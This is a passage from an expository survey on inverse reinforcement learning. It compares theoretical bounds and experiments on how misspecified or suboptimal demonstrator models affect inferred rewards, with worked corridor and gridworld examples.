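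Skalse proves that even with a correct model of the demonstrator, the inferred reward can be at the maximum distance of 1 from the true one if the assistant plans with a different discount factor from the demonstrator's. For example, someone might model a demonstrator's impatience correctly and then plan with a higher discount factor to help the demonstrator act more patiently. Opposite actions may be optimal at the new discount factor under rewards that were equivalent at the demonstrator's.

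The same applies to a wrong model of how the world works. Skalse and Abate describe a grid where the demonstrator's moves slip, so that a step to the right is equally likely to go straight or along either diagonal. Suppose the first of two rewards gives 1 for any step that ends further right and −1 for any step that ends further left. The second gives −1 for a straight step right, 2 for a diagonal step right, 1 for a straight step left and −2 for a diagonal step left. With slipping, choosing right earns 1 on average under both rewards, so both lead to the same behaviour. Without slipping, right is the best choice under the first reward and left is the best under the second. A learner that assumes exact moves would therefore favour the first reward after seeing the demonstrator go right, even if the second were the true one.

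Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse a preference. If someone barely cares which way they turn and goes right 50.1% of the time, underestimating that figure by 0.2 percentage points makes them appear to prefer left. Excluding rewards close to zero does not prevent this, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping, which has no effect on choices.

### Conditions under which better models help

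Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study a learner that estimates reward parameters θ by maximum likelihood. They measure reward error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure model error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the log of the ratio between each action's probability for the demonstrator and its probability under the model, averaged over the demonstrator's actions.

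For any dataset with continuous actions, one can construct a demonstrator that is as close to the model as desired in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. Each action in the dataset is this demonstrator's most likely one, so the result doesn't depend on unusual behavior.

In their example, the demonstrator chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the learner sees one choice. For a narrow range of rewards, the demonstrator is far more likely to choose numbers within a tiny interval around the observed one. The interval is so small that this hardly changes the demonstrator's overall behaviour, but it leads the learner to infer a different reward from the observed choice.

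Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the demonstrator's bias has to match the exact actions in the dataset. They exclude them by assuming that both the demonstrator and the model are strongly log-concave. This means that the log-probability of every action, plotted against the reward parameters, bends downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. They then prove that

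expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × expected KL divergence

The average on the right is over the states the demonstrator visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error, so a more accurate demonstrator model gives a tighter bound.

The guarantee is weakest when the learner considers rewards that would make the demonstrator very reliable, because c is then small. Suppose θ is the difference in value between two options and the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The curvature is then p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the demonstrator chooses the better option. If the learner considers only values of θ for which p is at most 73%, the multiplier 2/c is about 10. If it also considers values for which p is as high as 99%, the multiplier is about 200.

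Log-concavity fails in a simple navigation problem given by Hong and colleagues, and also for the corridor demonstrator. In layout A, that demonstrator goes left whatever the large prize is worth, so the log-probability of going left is flat instead of curved, and no positive c satisfies the assumption. Log-concavity seems natural in simple choices, where making chocolate more rewarding should not make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla.

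### A bound for short-sighted discounters

For a demonstrator with discount factor γ* and a learner that assumes γ̃, Hong and colleagues prove that

expected KL divergence ≤ 2|A|Rₘₐₓ |γ̃ − γ*| / ( (1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*) )

where |A| is the number of actions and Rₘₐₓ is the largest size of a reward. With 5 actions, a maximum reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.9 for the learner and 0.58 for the demonstrator, the right-hand side is

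2 × 5 × 1 × 0.32 / (0.1 × 0.42) ≈ 76

The limit of 76 on the divergence is too loose to be informative, because with these numbers the model never gives an action a probability low enough for the divergence to exceed about 21. The limit on the squared reward error is looser still, since it multiplies 76 by 2/c. To bring the limit on the divergence down to 0.1 for this demonstrator, the learner would have to know the discount factor to within about 0.0018. The formula also applies only to demonstrators who discount, not to those who ignore everything beyond a cutoff.

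### Tests with simulated and human demonstrators

The errors in Hong and colleagues' experiments were well below these limits. In three gridworlds, the demonstrator could head for a goal worth θ or stop at a waypoint worth 1, and the learner had to infer θ. The demonstrator had to avoid lava squares, and 30% of its moves went in an unintended direction. Some demonstrators discounted the future too steeply and so favoured the waypoint when it was closer. Others underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. For both biases, the reward error rose with the policy divergence and stayed small when the divergence was small.

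The bias's effect on behaviour predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did. As the mistake about slipping grew, the reward error rose faster in one gridworld than in the other two, but so did the policy divergence. A wrong parameter may cause little reward error if it hardly changes what the demonstrator does.

The second set of tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how the demonstrator flew. The simulated demonstrators either misjudged the effect of their engines or had not finished learning the game. The results were similar to those in the gridworlds.

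Hong and colleagues then collected flights from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was off-center. The learner's model of the demonstrator mixed the imitation policy with a near-optimal one. As the imitation policy's share grew, the learner inferred the pad's position more accurately.

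These tests measure the accuracy of the inferred reward, since the researchers knew the true one. But each learner had only one number to infer, and in the human test, the learner's model improved by moving directly towards the policy that generated the data. Adding a search budget to a Boltzmann model may instead bring it closer to human behavior in some states and further from it in others.

### Why the theories disagree

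The results disagree mainly because Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of reward parameters fits best. They treat the ambiguity of rewards as a separate issue, but in Skalse and Abate's analysis this ambiguity makes a wrong discount factor so harmful. Suppose the learner at the street corner already knew that the empty street was worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.89, it would infer that the restaurant is worth 9/0.89, or 10.11, which is almost right. With a factor of 0.58, it would infer 15.5. The error would grow gradually, and the learner would never infer that the restaurant is worth −1,000.

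Skalse objects that several rewards fit equally well in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish when log-concavity should hold. These objections are strongest when the learner can assign a separate reward to every state. When it infers only a few quantities, such as the values of two prizes, the assumption of a unique best fit is more reasonable.

The two groups also measure reward error differently. Suppose the restaurant is truly worth 4.5 and the learner infers 4.4. The squared error is only 0.01, but a right turn now seems to be worth 3.96 instead of 4.05, which makes the snack bar look better. Because the inferred reward reverses the ranking of the two turns, the STARC distance is 1, its maximum. An assistant that acts on this reward loses the entire difference in value between the turns, which is only 0.05.

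Hong and colleagues chose squared distance because the learner may not know where an assistant will use the reward, and some environments magnify even small disagreements. Their guarantee therefore limits error in the parameters but does not directly limit regret.

Neither theory gives much reason to expect a small reward error when the demonstrator's search is limited. The corridor demonstrator violates the conditions of both positive results, and it diverges greatly from the usual model. With β = 1 and the true prizes, the Boltzmann model gives a probability of only 1.4% to the left turn in layout A, which the demonstrator always makes.

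### When irrational behaviour is more informative

A demonstrator's limits can also make its behaviour more informative, if the learner models them correctly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example from driving. A far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether they prefer high or low speeds, so the learner can't tell which they prefer. A short-sighted driver starts to pass on the right if they prefer high speeds but not if they prefer low speeds, so the learner can infer the preference from what they do.

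Something similar can happen in the corridor. Suppose a snack one step to the left ends the trip, while to the right there is a coffee after one step and a prize worth 10 after four. If neither the snack nor the coffee is worth more than 3, a perfect planner always goes right for the prize. A three-step planner doesn't see the prize, so it goes right only if it likes the coffee at least as much as the snack. We can therefore learn from its choice how it compares the snack and the coffee, but not how much it values the prize.

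Chan and colleagues tested how common this is in 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 candidate rewards. The learner observed 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate. Its score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better. Giving every candidate equal probability would score 4.16.

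They simulated eight departures from optimal planning, including Boltzmann noise, steeper discounting and a fixed planning horizon. For seven of the eight, at least one strength of the bias led to better inference than optimal behaviour did, given enough data. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. With 30 steps, the most informative demonstrator overestimated its chances of good outcomes. The second most informative treated the outcomes of its actions as more random than they were, and the third was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10.

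These are the best settings for each bias, and many others made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. The learner also knew the exact form and strength of the bias. When it treated a biased demonstrator as noisily rational, it could end up with less confidence in the true reward than it had before watching. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

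This is direct evidence that a better demonstrator model can improve the inferred reward, at least for simulated demonstrators. The small set of candidate rewards made the task easier, because it always included the true reward and the learner could not choose extreme values to compensate for a wrong model.

### Assuming only a limit on the loss

A learner could also assume only a limit on how much value the demonstrator loses, without modelling how the demonstrator goes wrong. The learner then keeps every reward under which the observed behaviour loses no more than that limit. These rewards are called the feasible reward set.

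Suppose the learner knows that the small prize in the corridor is worth 2 and is inferring the value of the large one, L. It sees a perfect planner go right in layout A, which implies that L is at least 2.74 but sets no upper limit. It then sees the three-step planner go left. If it knows that this planner never loses more than 4.28, it can conclude that L is at most 10. The range from 2.74 to 10 includes the true value, 10, which the learner would rule out if it assumed that the three-step planner was optimal.

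*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies this combination of one optimal demonstrator and several suboptimal ones with known limits on their losses. In its simplest example, the optimal demonstrator takes one action and a suboptimal demonstrator takes another, and each action has a reward between 0 and 1. The optimal demonstrator's choice rules out half of all possible pairs of rewards. If the suboptimal demonstrator loses at most 0.1, the two rewards can differ by at most 0.1, and 9.5% of all possible pairs remain. If it loses at most 0.5, 37.5% remain.

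A suboptimal demonstrator is therefore most informative when it behaves differently from the optimal one but loses little reward by doing so. It adds nothing if it behaves identically, or if the limit on its loss is 1/(1 − γ) or more, since no policy can lose more than that when rewards are between 0 and 1.

Poiani and colleagues show that suboptimal demonstrators can reduce only part of the ambiguity about the reward. They write every feasible reward as a shaping term minus a penalty for each action that the optimal demonstrator never takes. When a suboptimal demonstrator takes one of these actions, that limits the penalty for it. This adds no restriction on the shaping term, so the learner still cannot tell whether someone likes the empty street or only the restaurant at the end of it.

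### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

If everyone searches only a short way ahead, there may be no optimal demonstrator to observe. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, therefore use only the limits on each demonstrator's loss. They describe demonstrator k by dₖ, the share of discounted time it spends on each combination of state and action. A reward r is feasible if, for every k,

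(highest possible value of r · d) − r · dₖ ≤ εₖ

Here r · d is the average reward from behaviour d, and εₖ is the declared limit on the demonstrator's loss. The rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, which fixes their scale. These conditions are linear, so linear programming can search the feasible set.

If the declared limits are correct, new demonstrators never rule out the true reward, and they can shrink the set of candidate rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if a new demonstrator spends enough time on untried combinations and its limit is low enough. For example, if earlier demonstrators covered 100 combinations and the new one spends 20% of its time on others, a limit below 0.2/100 = 0.002 is sufficient. With 2,000 combinations, this threshold is four times the average reward of 0.0005, so it is not very strict.

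They also show when the truly optimal policy will be nearly optimal under every remaining reward. This happens if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and those demonstrators have low limits on their losses. It can also happen without a near-optimal demonstrator, but then the demonstrators must cover enough different situations. For every reward under which the optimal policy would look bad, some demonstrator's limit must be tight enough to rule that reward out.

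Even then, the set always includes a reward that is equal everywhere, which is useless for planning because it makes every policy look optimal. Kim and colleagues avoid this reward by choosing the member of the set that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be worse, such as acting at random. The final reward depends on this choice as well as on the demonstrations.

The method was tested on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that moved the demonstrator to another square. Each demonstrator planned optimally using only the portals it knew. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and in the other, each knew a single, different portal. The table shows how much lower the truly optimal policy scored under the inferred reward than the policy that was best under that reward.

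| Test | Demonstrators | Limits on loss | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly knowledgeable | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Increasingly knowledgeable | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One portal each | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy learner hardly improved when every demonstrator knew only one portal, because it rewarded what they did most often, including their shared mistakes. The other method combined what each demonstrator did well. These results are encouraging, but they do not show how well an assistant would perform, because the score does not measure regret under the true reward. A reward that was equal everywhere would achieve a perfect score of 0.

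In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues used a language model to learn a scoring rule from five simulated demonstrators, each limited to one of five arithmetic tools. They then checked how often the rule ranked a correct answer above one with at most one wrong tool call. It did so 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy and 50% for a rule that scored every answer equally. This is better evidence about the reward, because a rule that scores every answer equally does not get a perfect score.

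### Where the limits come from

The guarantees depend on loss limits that are hard to know. The learner could infer that the large prize's value, L, was at most 10 only because it was given the three-step planner's maximum loss of 4.28, and calculating that number requires the true prize values. With a limit of 1, it would have inferred that L was at most 4.44, which excludes its true value. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and gradually tightening them while checking how well the learned reward performs, which requires an independent way to judge performance. A limit on loss is also an assumption about what the demonstrator wants, since behaviour alone cannot rule out a demonstrator that minimises reward.

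More demonstrators do not help if they all overlook the same thing. Suppose the learner sees only three-step planners, whose loss is limited to 4.28 in layout A and is zero in layout B, where both prizes are two steps away. However many of them it watches, it can conclude only that L is between 2 and 10. The large prize is worth fetching in layout A only if L is above 2.74, so this range does not determine which way to go. An assistant that minimizes its worst possible regret would still go right, because it would lose at most 0.44 by going right (if L were 2) but could lose 4.28 by going left (if L were 10).
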